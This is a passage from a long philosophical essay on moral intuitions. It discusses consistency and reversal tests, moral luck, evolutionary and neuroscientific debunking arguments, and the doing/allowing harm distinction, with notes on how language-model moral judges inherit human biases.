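An invariance test works only when both versions state the same facts. Most moral arguments concern cases that differ in some fact, and the dispute is about whether the difference matters. In 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described the usual form of these disputes, which they called moral consistency reasoning. One person points out that another has judged two cases differently although they seem alike in every way that matters. The other then has to name a relevant difference or change one of the judgments. Neither side needs a moral theory to do this, and children argue this way when they complain that a brother gets to stay up later.

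Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian, used this kind of reasoning in an argument about famine first published in 1972. A man walks past a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. He can easily wade in and save the child, but doing so will ruin his shoes. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong for him to walk on, but also that he does nothing wrong when he buys new shoes, even though a charity could have used the money to help save a child abroad.

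The next step is to look for a difference that would justify both judgments, changing one feature at a time as in an experiment. One difference is distance. But if the man could rescue the child in the pond by remote control from another continent, and would lose the same shoes, refusing would still seem wrong. Another difference is that thousands of other people could help the child abroad. But if a dozen people stood around the pond and did nothing, the man would still have to wade in.

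Some differences hold up better. The man can see that wading in will work, while a donor has to rely on a charity's estimate. The man also has to make only one sacrifice, but someone who gave money every time it could save a child would soon have very little left. We can test this second difference by imagining that the man finds another drowning child in the pond every morning. Many people are less sure that he must ruin a pair of shoes every day for the rest of his life, so the total sacrifice does seem to matter. If it does, the reasoning doesn't establish Singer's most demanding conclusion, that people should keep giving until they would lose something nearly as important as what they could save. It is still a reason against giving nothing, because someone who gives nothing has not yet made the sacrifice that might excuse him.

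Consistency reasoning can therefore show that a set of judgments is unstable unless someone gives a reason for treating the cases differently, and it often shows which reasons are inadequate. It suits an AI judge, which can generate a dozen variations of a case in seconds and point out conflicts between a user's answers without imposing a moral theory. But the method relies on people's sense of which differences matter, and it would be less reliable if that sense also changed with the wording. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not change people's judgments of relevance, although he does not consider its findings entirely favorable to those who trust moral intuitions.

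The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a variant in 2006. Their reversal test is meant to catch status quo bias, a preference for the way things are simply because they are that way. In their main example, many people object to medical treatments that would make humans more intelligent, but few of them want humans to become less intelligent. Anyone who thinks a change in either direction would be bad must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and Bostrom and Ord ask for an explanation of why humans would happen to be at that level.

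There might be a good reason to keep things as they are. Change can be costly or dangerous, and evolution may have produced a balance that people would be unwise to disturb. Bostrom and Ord added a second step to account for the cost of change. In their example, a chemical is about to get into the water supply and lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors prevent the loss with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become cleverer than before unless somebody acts to stop it. A person who would let this happen cannot have objected to greater intelligence as such. An adviser who tells the son with the sick mother to leave things as they are in both versions of his question should likewise give him a reason.

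### Luck, blame and reflection

Reflective endorsement involves far more than comparing a pair of cases. In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a person starts from her "considered judgments", those she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing personal at stake. Where these clash with her principles, she adjusts whichever she is less sure of. Norman Daniels, who developed the method further in the 1970s, distinguished a narrow version from a wide one. The narrow version mostly makes her existing views more coherent. In the wide version, she also considers rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and what is known about people and societies, including psychology. She can then find out what caused her judgments and decide whether she is happy for them to have such causes.

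The effect of luck on blame is a good test case. Two men drive home equally drunk. One hits a tree, and the other hits a girl who happens to be crossing the road. Most people say that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, yet the second driver seems to deserve more blame. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this puzzle, known as moral luck, famous in the 1970s.

In 2019 the philosophers Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested whether people hold both views. When each participant read about only one agent, participants judged the unlucky agent more harshly than the lucky one. When they read about both, the great majority judged the two equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong. The harsher judgments seem to have arisen because people who learned that something terrible had happened thought it had been more likely to happen, and so thought the agent more careless.

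If that explanation is right, most people would reject the effect on blame. The driver who killed a girl was no drunker than the one who hit a tree. A bad result can be evidence of carelessness, since careless people cause more accidents, so a judge who doesn't know how a driver behaved may reasonably take it into account. But once the judge knows what both drivers did, the result is no further evidence of how careless they were. This goes further than a failed invariance test, because the two cases differ in a serious fact, and people who see them together mostly decide that it should not affect blame.

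Showing people both cases may itself influence their answers, though, because it makes the one difference between the cases very obvious, and some participants may give equal ratings for fear of looking inconsistent. Kneer and Machery also found that punishment depended on the outcome much more than blame did. In their first study, whose figures Demaree-Cotton sets out, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether people who do the same thing, but have different results by chance, should receive different punishments. About 20% of participants outside universities agreed, compared with 29% or 45% of philosophers, depending on which cases they had read first. So the philosophers, who had presumably thought longest about the question, were more willing to let luck count, but they were also the group swayed by the order of the cases. The evidence that the effect is a bias is about as good as such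 evidence gets for blame, but some people seem to be following a principle when they judge punishment, as the conservative managers in Pizarro and Uhlmann's study thought they were.

Researchers have not yet tested every effect this far. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, asked people in China and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about a crash. When a car suddenly changes lane, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid it, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. The vehicle has a human driver in one version and drives itself in the other. On a scale from 1 to 10, people's average blame rating was 5.24 for the human driver and 6.73 for the machine. GPT-4's ratings were 3.80 and 6.72, a gap nearly twice as large. GPT-3.5 also blamed the machine more, though in an earlier experiment with a different crash it had blamed both about equally.

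Chu and colleagues call this a bias but leave open whether it is justified. People may have good reason to distrust a new technology, to hold it to a higher standard than a tired human, or to put pressure on its makers to improve it. The wording of the question also matters, because participants who read about the machine had to rate the driving system together with its manufacturer, and a company that designs a car for thousands of roads has had more opportunity to prevent a crash than a driver with half a second to react. When the researchers asked how responsible the driverless car itself was in four other accidents, GPT-3.5 rated it less responsible than a human driver in all four, and GPT-4 did so in two.

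Each participant in the supermarket vehicle experiment read only one version, so nobody knows whether they would still judge the two differently after reading both. Showing people both versions might reveal that the harsher verdict is a mistake, like the extra blame for the unlucky driver, or that people can give a reason for it that they stand by. Until someone runs that test, companies can only guess whether to train the effect out of their models.

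### What the tests cannot settle

Consistency reasoning shows that two judgments conflict, but not which one to give up. A man who realises that he has blamed the unlucky driver more than the lucky one can blame the first less or the second more. The order effect in the trolley cases may even come from consistency reasoning. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge may notice that turning the switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly. Someone who starts with the switch does not usually become more tolerant of pushing. Both groups could be trying to treat like cases alike and still disagree about the switch because they started with different cases.

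When two moral judgments conflict, giving up the one held less firmly is an unreliable rule, because people can be very firm about judgments that are badly wrong. The British philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgments had to apply to everyone alike, imagined a "fanatic", a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would agree to his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. This man treats like cases alike and might still do so after long reflection, so he could pass both tests. To explain why he is still wrong, his critics have to argue about what matters, not only about whether his views fit together. An AI judge could likewise be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about what matters.

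People can also use reflection to find reasons for what they already think. Haidt's interviews about harmless taboo violations suggested that ordinary people do this, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study suggested that philosophers do too. They asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Among those who had read the cases in an order that tended to make their verdicts differ, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read them in an order that tended to make their verdicts more alike. Apparently some of them had fitted the principle to the verdicts they had just given. The effect did not reappear in the 2015 study, so it may be weak or depend on details of the questionnaire.

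A language model's stated reasons may also have little to do with what produced its verdict. Chu and colleagues had the models explain their ratings and then compared the explanations for human and machine drivers. GPT-4, for instance, wrote that the human driver and the automated system had each failed to handle the situation safely, which does not explain why it blamed the system so much more. A developer who asked the model to reflect on its own bias would get a fluent answer but have little idea how far to trust it.

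Finally, people who start from different judgments may all reflect well and still disagree. Rawls's method doesn't rule this out, and the possibility is a problem for one of the best-known proposals for directing AI. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people were better informed, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. It applies reflective endorsement to everybody at once, and its appeal is that the AI would neither copy people's present prejudices nor impose its makers' theory.

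Yudkowsky knew that people's idealised wishes might conflict, and he wanted the AI to act only where they agreed. This precaution is sensible, but it could leave the AI without guidance on many of the effects that people argue about. A thoughtful retributivist and a thoughtful utilitarian might learn every relevant fact, hear every argument and still disagree about whether a murderer ought to suffer. Somebody would also have to decide what the idealised people learn, and in what order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers judged the switch case differently depending on what they had read a minute earlier. Over years of reflection, such accidents of order might cancel out, or each one might influence the next, and no experiment has run long enough to show which.

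## Arguments that discredit moral intuitions by their origins

When thoughtful people go on disagreeing, one of them may try to show that the other's judgments come from a source nobody should trust. Suppose a woman is sure that her brother stole her ring, and then remembers that she got the idea from a dream. He may still have stolen it. But her feeling of certainty is no longer evidence, and she should stop believing it until she finds some. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because of the process that produced it. The moral version runs as follows:

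1. People make a certain moral judgment because of a certain psychological process.
2. That process does not respond to what matters morally.
3. So the fact that the judgment feels right is no reason to believe it.

Psychologists can test line 1, which is a causal premise, but no experiment can establish line 2, which is a moral premise. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, use racial bias to show how the two combine. If researchers found that people blame black defendants more because of unconscious associations with race, those verdicts would lose their support, because race has no bearing on guilt. The link between blame and these associations would be an empirical finding, but the claim that race has no bearing on guilt is a moral one.

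With an argument like this, a developer of an AI judge who knew where each human tendency came from could drop those with bad causes and keep the rest, without first deciding which moral theory is true. Peter Singer and the American psychologist Joshua Greene went further and thought that the argument discredits the intuitions behind deontology without discrediting utilitarianism.

### Singer's argument from evolution

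David Hume observed that people naturally love their children more than their nephews and their nephews more than their cousins, and that their ideas of duty follow the same order. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, adds an explanation that Hume lacked. Relatives share genes, so genes that make an animal favour its relatives tend to spread. Singer traces fairness to the trading of favours, as when monkeys pick parasites off one another and attack or shun those that don't do the same in return.

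Singer explains the trolley cases in a similar way. For most of their history, human beings and their ancestors lived in small groups and could kill only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stone as a club. They evolved strong emotional reactions to such violence. Nobody could kill by diverting a train until a century or two ago, so turning a switch doesn't set off the reaction. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

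Singer criticises people who treat evolution as a moral guide, and he admits that scientific data cannot prove a moral view without some moral argument. Opponents of utilitarianism usually argue that it would require a sheriff to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, that this is obviously wrong, and that the theory must therefore be false. Singer replies that if the sense that this is obviously wrong is only a reaction left over from evolution, utilitarians can ignore it. For the same reason, he sees little point in Rawls's reflective equilibrium unless it allows people to throw out all of the judgments they started with.

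### Greene's brain scans

In experiments published in 2001, Greene and four colleagues looked for the emotional reaction in the brain. Berker (2009) describes the experiments in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. Two groups of nine people lay in a scanner that tracks oxygen in the blood, a sign of which brain areas are active. Each person read about 50 to 60 short problems and pressed a button to say whether a proposed action was "appropriate". About a third of the problems had nothing to do with morality. In one, the question was whether a farm worker should turn his machine to harvest twenty bushels of turnips instead of ten.

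The researchers divided the moral problems into personal and impersonal ones. A problem was personal if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. They summed this up as "me hurt you". The definition covers pushing a man off a bridge but not diverting a trolley.

Personal problems produced more activity in several brain areas that scientists associate with emotion, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with abstract reasoning and problem solving. On personal problems, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" and 5.0 to answer "inappropriate", perhaps because those who approved had to overcome a reaction first. There was no comparable gap on impersonal problems.

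Greene concluded that two kinds of mental process compete to produce moral verdicts. Quick emotional processes drive the judgments typical of deontology, and slower "cognitive" processes, by which he meant unemotional ones, drive those typical of consequentialism. In the bridge case, on his account, an emotional response overrides the calculation that five lives are more than one. His theory was surprising because philosophers had more often linked deontology with reason and consequentialism with feeling. In a 2008 essay, Greene went further and argued that deontological philosophers mostly build justifications for verdicts their emotions would have reached anyway.

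### What became of the evidence

Later analyses did not support the difference in response times. The researchers had pooled every answer to every personal problem, and some of those problems were hardly dilemmas. In one, a young architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Nearly everyone quickly answered "inappropriate", which lowered the average time for that answer. When Greene and his colleagues later removed such cases, they found no reliable difference. In 2009 another team reanalysed the data and concluded that the results contradicted the prediction. Singer had relied on the timing in 2005 as a sign that reasoning can overcome an emotional response.

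The brain-scan results have held up better, but they don't fit Greene's theory neatly. In a larger study, activity in one area linked to emotion was associated with *consequentialist* answers to personal problems. Greene suggested that consequentialist judgments use a milder kind of emotion, one that works like a currency for weighing options rather than an alarm. Berker found no evidence for this apart from Greene's sense of how the cases feel.

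Later experiments gave mixed support. A demanding mental task slowed people's consequentialist answers but not their deontological ones, as the theory predicts. However, people gave just as many consequentialist answers with the task as without it, which the theory does not predict. Patients with damage to a brain area linked to emotion approved of personal harm more often than other people did. Critics replied that the damage also reached an area linked to reasoning. Berker adds that many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so it is strange for a moral theorist to hold them up as models.

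The biggest difficulty is how the problems were sorted. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable swings them to safety but crushes a bystander. This fits Greene's "me hurt you" definition of a personal problem, yet Kamm thought it permissible, and Greene has accepted that his definition does not work. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the 2001 problems, a majority thought that only 5 of the 19 personal problems and 10 of the 22 impersonal ones set a deontological option against a consequentialist one.

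Approving of harm in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of concern for everyone's welfare. A man who would push his boss off a building, for example, is considering only his own well-being. Researchers who score an AI system as "utilitarian" because it accepts such harms could likewise be mistaking a willingness to harm for concern about everyone's welfare.

### The moral premise

Berker thinks that something like the two-process theory may still be true, and asks what would follow if it were. Showing that deontological judgments are emotional would not be enough to discredit them, because emotion may be a good way of noticing that something is wrong. Someone who feels sick at the sight of a man beating a child has not made an error. Calling the emotions shortcuts would not help either, since that raises Sunstein's problem of proving that a moral shortcut has gone wrong.

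Berker says the best version of the argument is that deontological reactions respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", and that this makes no moral difference. But the brain scans are not part of this version. The reaction to the bridge case would be just as suspect if it came from an unemotional part of the brain and still depended on mere closeness. A deontologist would trust even a purely emotional reaction if it responded to the use of a man's body to stop the trolley. The argument depends on an intuition about which factors are morally relevant, and Greene and Singer did not get that intuition from brain scans.

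Berker grants that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with his bare hands or from a distance, but he denies that this distinction explains people's reactions. Someone who opens a trap door from far away and makes a man fall through it hasn't touched him, but has still started a new threat to his life. The factor sounds irrelevant when it is described as "closeness", but not when it is described as "starting a new threat that seriously injures somebody".

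In 2009, Greene and his colleagues proposed a new explanation, that people object to intentional harm when the killer's own muscles deliver the force. But they also found that people who weren't sure that pushing someone off the bridge would save the five were more likely to condemn it. Some participants may have thought that the plan would fail, which is a good reason to condemn the push.

A deontologist can also turn the argument around and say that consequentialist judgments come from a process that ignores something important, namely that people are separate and one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. A brain scan could not show that she is wrong. Berker allows neuroscience only an indirect role. It may offer valuable hints, as a friend might by suggesting which theorem to try in a proof, but the moral argument has to stand without them.

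This argument is convincing about brain imaging, but psychology has a larger role than Berker's title suggests. People often don't know what their reactions respond to, and nobody can apply the moral premise until psychologists find out.

### Whether the argument spares utilitarianism

Evolution presumably shaped every human capacity, including those that utilitarians rely on, so debunking arguments might discredit utilitarian judgments too. Singer saw this problem and replied that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is different from the reaction to pushing. He thought the judgment might be a "rational intuition", something people grasp by reason. Natural selection gives people no reason to care about strangers merely because they are human, so a principle that counts everyone's good equally is unlikely to be its product. In 2012 he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek used a debunking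 argument against egoism, the principle that each person should pursue her own good. If that argument works, it removes one of impartial benevolence's main rivals.

The reply protects only part of utilitarianism. Utilitarians need to believe both that everyone counts equally and that something, such as happiness or the absence of pain, is valuable. Evolution easily explains why creatures hate pain and fear death. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a judgment, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, and without that belief, the principle of counting everyone's pain equally gives no reason to prevent any of it. The belief that everyone counts equally may also have developed from evolved attitudes. People who already care about their own children can be persuaded to care about other people's, as in Singer's argument about the drowning child, but that argument is no more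 reliable than the evolved concern it starts from.

In 2011, Kahane concluded that it was "utterly implausible" that evolutionary arguments could discredit a few moral beliefs and leave the rest alone. Richard Joyce argues that evolution leaves all moral beliefs unjustified. Sharon Street argues that this would be true if moral truths were independent of what anyone thinks or feels, and she takes this as a reason to doubt that they are. Both avoid discrediting science along with morality because accurate beliefs about things like predators help animals survive, whereas moral beliefs could help people survive without being true.

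Kumar and May answer that this depends on what morality is. Early humans lived by cooperating, and evolution seems to have given them concern for others, a sense of fairness and a dislike of unprovoked violence. If morality is largely about how people can live together on terms they could all accept, evolution pushed them in roughly the right direction. Kumar and May compare a child who learns from her mother's anger. Anger itself has nothing to do with right and wrong, but if her mother gets angry mostly when people lie, cheat or steal, the child will learn some morality. To claim that evolution led people away from the moral truth, someone needs some idea of what that truth is.

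### Rini's regress

A debunker needs moral judgments to criticise moral judgments, and the origins of those can be questioned in turn. In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini argued that this questioning never ends. Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, illustrates her argument with an experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues. They used a version of the switch case in which the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would kill the five if nobody were on the loop to stop it. People's verdicts depended on whether they had read another case first, and which one. This is awkward for Singer, who relies on the popular verdict about the loop to show that people do not really object to using a person as a means.

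To discredit these verdicts, a debunker has to say that moral truth does not depend on the order in which people read about cases. Rini thinks people believe this because they have considered particular acts and found that none becomes wrong by being read about second. She compares this to testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, which requires knowing which things are spiders. But if some moral judgments have turned out to be unreliable, the similar ones used to test them come under suspicion too. Checking those takes further moral judgments, which also need checking, and so on without end.

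Yeo replies that people don't have to infer from particular acts that two cases can't differ morally if everything else about them is the same. This may simply seem true once they think about what morality is. He also points to debunking arguments that rely mainly on other kinds of fact. For example, sympathy makes people underestimate the pain of those outside their own group and feel for robots that are being treated roughly. Judgments based on sympathy can therefore go wrong because people are mistaken about who is in pain.

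The regress is a serious problem only when the judgments used to discredit moral intuitions resemble those intuitions. "The order of reading does not matter" is nothing like a verdict about a man on a loop of track, and it is hard to see why doubts about that verdict should extend to a judgment about reading order. "It does not matter whether the killer uses his muscles" is closer to the disputed verdicts, though most people accept it. "It does not matter whether the victim is used as a means" is one side of the dispute about the bridge, so a debunker who relies on it has assumed the conclusion.

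### Narrow arguments work better

Kumar and May think that debunking arguments fail when they try to discredit too many moral intuitions, because clearly bad causes usually have little influence on our intuitions and the very influential causes are usually not clearly bad.

Disgust is an example of an unreliable influence on moral judgment that has only a small effect. The philosopher Daniel Kelly argued that judgments based on disgust are unjustified because disgust evolved to protect people from infection and errs on the side of caution. But when experimenters provoke disgust unrelated to the case, verdicts become only slightly harsher, and a 2015 analysis of many such experiments found no significant effect after correcting for publication bias. Disgust at the act itself may affect people's judgments more, but it may also be a response to something morally relevant.

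Kumar and May make much the same argument about framing effects, relying on Demaree-Cotton's overly generous estimate of how many verdicts stay the same when the framing changes. May had made a similar argument elsewhere, and *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) disputes his figures and argues that framing effects would be a problem even if those figures were right.

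By 2014 Greene was arguing that the use of muscular force affects people's moral judgments mainly when someone actively causes harm and intends it as a means to an end. This describes people's reactions better than muscular force alone does, but the combination is close to the legal idea of battery and no longer looks morally irrelevant. Greene also argued in 2014 that automatic reactions are unreliable about unfamiliar problems, those with which people have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. He wrote that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people's instincts about such problems were reliably good.

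Kumar and May accept that instincts are untrustworthy without experience, but doubt that deontological intuitions generally lack it. People's feelings about property may hinder efforts to address modern inequality, while their feelings about autonomy and self-respect help them see what is wrong with slavery. The story of the brother and sister, Haidt's standard example of a reaction without a reason, is also less clear than it looked, because a 2015 study found that most participants did not believe such an act would be harmless.

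Kumar and May recommend combining consistency reasoning with experiments, which can identify the difference that leads people to judge two similar cases differently. If that difference is irrelevant, people cannot justifiably keep both judgments. One study found that judges granted parole in about 65% of cases after a meal and in almost none just before one. A single study is not enough to establish that hunger affected these decisions. Even if it did, it would not follow that the judges were too harsh when hungry, since they may have been too lenient after eating.

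The difference that an intuition responds to also has to be described correctly. Someone who supports affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones may seem to care about skin colour, which is irrelevant, when he really cares about how each group has been treated. An argument based on skin colour would discredit a view he doesn't hold.

### What a model learns from its teachers

These arguments also apply to language models. A model has no ancestors who fought with stones, but it learned its verdict on the bridge from human writing. Stating the verdict calmly doesn't make it more reliable than the human reaction behind it. The amount of text doesn't help much either, because writers who share one inherited reaction don't provide much independent evidence, even if there are a million of them.

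How far these arguments discredit a model's moral verdicts depends on what the model learned besides people's intuitions. People's writing also contains court judgments, arguments on both sides, and long experience of what happens when people break a rule for the sake of a good result. A verdict that draws on these has better support than the same verdict based only on a gut reaction. But neither the verdict nor the model's explanation of it reliably shows whether it came from these sources or from a gut reaction.

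The model's utilitarian answers also come from human writing, so the developer cannot assume that they are the ones reasoning has corrected. The evidence never showed that people who took longer over the footbridge dilemma had reasoned better. So even if the long chain of reasoning that many current models write before they answer resembles Greene's slow, calculating process, that is not a reason to trust the answer more.

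Some AI tendencies have no human source, such as the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in a chatbot but not in people. A debunking argument is as strong as it can be here, because the wording clearly affects the answer and almost everyone agrees that it shouldn't. Invariance tests are an easy way to find such causes.

More testing does not supply the moral premise. Suppose tests show that a model condemns killing one person to save five only when the killer uses his own muscles. To remove the difference, a developer has to decide that muscles are irrelevant, and then whether the model should approve of both killings or condemn both. The tests don't show which is right. If the developer leaves the decision to the model, its answer will probably be that muscles are irrelevant, and that is probably correct. But the model learned this from the same writers it learned to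 condemn the push from, so Rini's question applies again. The best answer is that people with opposed moral theories agree that muscles are irrelevant. That answer still relies on human judgment, and it doesn't work when the theories disagree, as they do about using a person as a means.

An AI judge could use Greene's later argument to help decide when to distrust common reactions, but this would change little of the advice that people usually want. Questions about partners, parents and friends are among the most familiar moral questions, and Greene thinks that private individuals should nearly always respect conventional moral rules. His doubts apply to new problems, such as how to use a new technology, but the model's training text also contains little human experience with those problems.

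The need for a moral premise also affects how a judge should talk to people. Suppose a woman asks whether to spend her savings on her mother's care or give them to a charity that would save several strangers. A chatbot could truthfully tell her that her preference for her mother is a product of evolution. If it offered this as a reason to choose the charity, it would be presenting a moral opinion as a scientific finding. If it thinks a stranger's life matters as much as her mother's, it would do better to say so and explain why, so that she can disagree.

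## Doing harm and allowing harm

An adviser can state a moral premise openly and still be wrong about it. Philosophers have argued for half a century over whether causing harm is morally different from allowing it, and psychologists have measured how much people think the difference matters. Many of the psychologists' cases concern medical risks, so people could be wrong about those cases and still be right about killing one person to save others.

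### What the experiments found

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students gave the highest number of vaccine deaths per 10,000 at which a government should still make the vaccine compulsory. The vaccine saves lives overall if it kills 9 or fewer. Only 9% of the students answered 9 or more, while 57% chose a number from 1 to 8 and 23% would tolerate no deaths.

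In a country with a million children, the disease would kill 1,000 of them. Giving every child a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 would kill 600, so it would save 400 lives overall. Someone who tolerates at most 5 vaccine deaths in 10,000 would reject this vaccine, and 400 more children would die. Someone who tolerates none would reject even a vaccine that kills 1 in 10,000, which would save 900 lives. For a single child, the vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 cuts the risk of death from 0.10% to 0.06%, so a parent who refuses it chooses the larger risk for her own child.

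Ritov and Baron also varied how children died. In a second experiment, 24 students said they would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than 5.5 in 10,000 children, on average. They accepted up to 7.1 deaths per 10,000 when the vaccine was harmless but sometimes failed to prevent the disease, although the same number of deaths means the same risk to a child in both cases. One student in a pilot study said they would feel more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for a death from flu, and added "sounds strange, I know".

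In a story from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), John will play the tennis champion Ivan Lendl in a club final and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or says nothing while Lendl orders the dressing. Of 57 participants, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one thought the reverse. Most of those who saw a difference said that John did more to cause the illness when he spoke. The gap narrowed in a version where Lendl orders the dressing just as John is about to recommend it, which makes it clear that John would have spoken if he had needed to. Of the 33 participants who thought John's intention in that version was the same either way, 10 judged the recommendation worse and none judged the silence worse.

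In another experiment, participants read about an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that removes this risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage. In 13% of answers, they rated doing nothing above treating. When the researchers swapped the two risks, only 2% of answers favoured treating, which was now the riskier option.

Later work broadly confirms the effect. *Omission bias*, a 313-participant replication of one of Spranca and colleagues' experiments, again found that people judge harm by action more harshly than harm by omission. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, pooled 21 samples and found a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people judged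 morality or blame than when they made decisions.

### Whether the vaccine studies show a bias

In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision* (2003), Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb doubted that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate. They gave questionnaires to 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. They argued that the measures used in earlier studies could make most people seem opposed to vaccinating when they were not. In their data, people's choices depended more on how much they expected to regret a bad outcome, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

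Connolly and Reb also argued that even if such a reluctance exists, earlier researchers had not shown it to be a bias. A mother who knows she would never forgive herself if a vaccine killed her child has some reason to refuse it. Ritov and Baron had already answered that refusing on these grounds is a kind of selfishness, because the decision-maker is sparing herself regret while someone else bears the risk of death. They also thought that people might stop feeling the extra regret if they changed their minds about omissions. The charge of selfishness is a good answer when a child's life is at stake, but it has less force when an adult decides about her own treatment, because she bears both the risk and the regret.

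Real parents may also disagree about the facts. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) reports a survey of subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who did not vaccinate were more likely to believe that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice. Such parents may be mistaken about medicine rather than morality.

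*The omission strategy* proposes another explanation, that people prefer not to act because they expect others to blame them more for acting. People condemn a poisoner more than someone who withholds the antidote, even when the intentions and results are the same. Anyone who knows this has a selfish reason to do nothing. An AI adviser that learned caution from such people might protect the person deciding from blame at the expense of the person who might die.

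### Rights over one's own body

The philosopher Philippa Foot, whose work gave rise to the trolley cases, compared a judge who can frame an innocent man to save five people from a riot with a driver who can steer a runaway trolley towards one person or five. She thought the driver should steer towards the one person but the judge must not kill the innocent man. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* presents her explanation, the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible, while the judge has to choose between killing one person and letting five die.

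This explanation relies on a distinction between negative rights, which protect people from interference, and positive rights, which entitle them to help. Foot thought that negative rights are generally stronger, so it takes more to justify harming a person than to justify leaving him without help. On her view, people can still have a duty to help, and a man who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to save his shoes has no excuse.

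In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tries to explain why negative rights should be stronger than positive rights. He considers a man trapped on a road, whom a driver could run over to reach other people in time to save them. If morality allowed this whenever the others stood to gain more than the man would lose, Quinn says, the man's body would not really be his and would seem "rather to belong to the human community". For it to be his, his say over what happens to it must sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs.

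This argument makes consent central. Quinn defends a right not to be harmed against one's wishes. If the right applied regardless of what the person wanted, a man could not authorise a surgeon to cut him open, and the right would give him no more control over his body than he had without it.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown why negative rights in particular should come first. People could get some control over their bodies by giving priority to any set of rights, such as those concerning the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard replied that a person's body can be threatened in two ways. Other people can damage or take it, as when someone steals a kidney. Moral requirements could also make it available to others, for example if she had to give up a kidney whenever a stranger needed it more than she did. For her body to belong to her, she needs both a rule against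 doing harm, which protects her from other people's actions, and permission to allow harm in some cases, which protects her from unlimited demands.

Woollard's argument explains why the two rules belong together, but a consequentialist can object that it protects everyone's control over their bodies except when they most need help. A rule that lets others stand by does not help a drowning man keep his body. Woollard can answer that the permission has limits and does not cover easy rescues, though somebody must then decide how great a burden on the rescuer makes a rescue optional.

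### Two drownings in a bath

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom planning to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that when killing someone is worse than letting someone die, the reason must be some other difference, such as a worse motive.

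Quinn replies that the distinction concerns what can justify a harm, and neither man has any justification. In his analogy, the police need less reason than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a neighbour, and may be worse. Similarly, letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing him, yet just as wicked when nothing justifies it.

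Frances Kamm doubts that the two cases are morally equal. She thinks that if killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. The argument won't persuade people who don't share that intuition.

Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, rejects the distinction but found a fault in Rachels's reasoning. Rachels assumed that if a factor ever matters, it must make the same difference in every pair of cases, but factors can interact. A critic who finds one pair in which killing is no worse than letting die must also account for the pairs in which it seems much worse, such as Quinn's case of the driver on the road.

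### What the difference consists in

Kagan and another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, posed a more serious challenge to defenders of the distinction, which was to say what the difference between doing and allowing harm is. One suggestion is that a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had he never existed. Kagan imagined a new king whose younger brother has wasted his inheritance. The king refuses to feed him, and he starves to death. If the king had never been born, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. By this test the king killed him, although he plainly only let him die.

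Another suggestion is that a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had they acted differently. On this view, anyone who watches a swimmer drown when they could have saved her has killed her.

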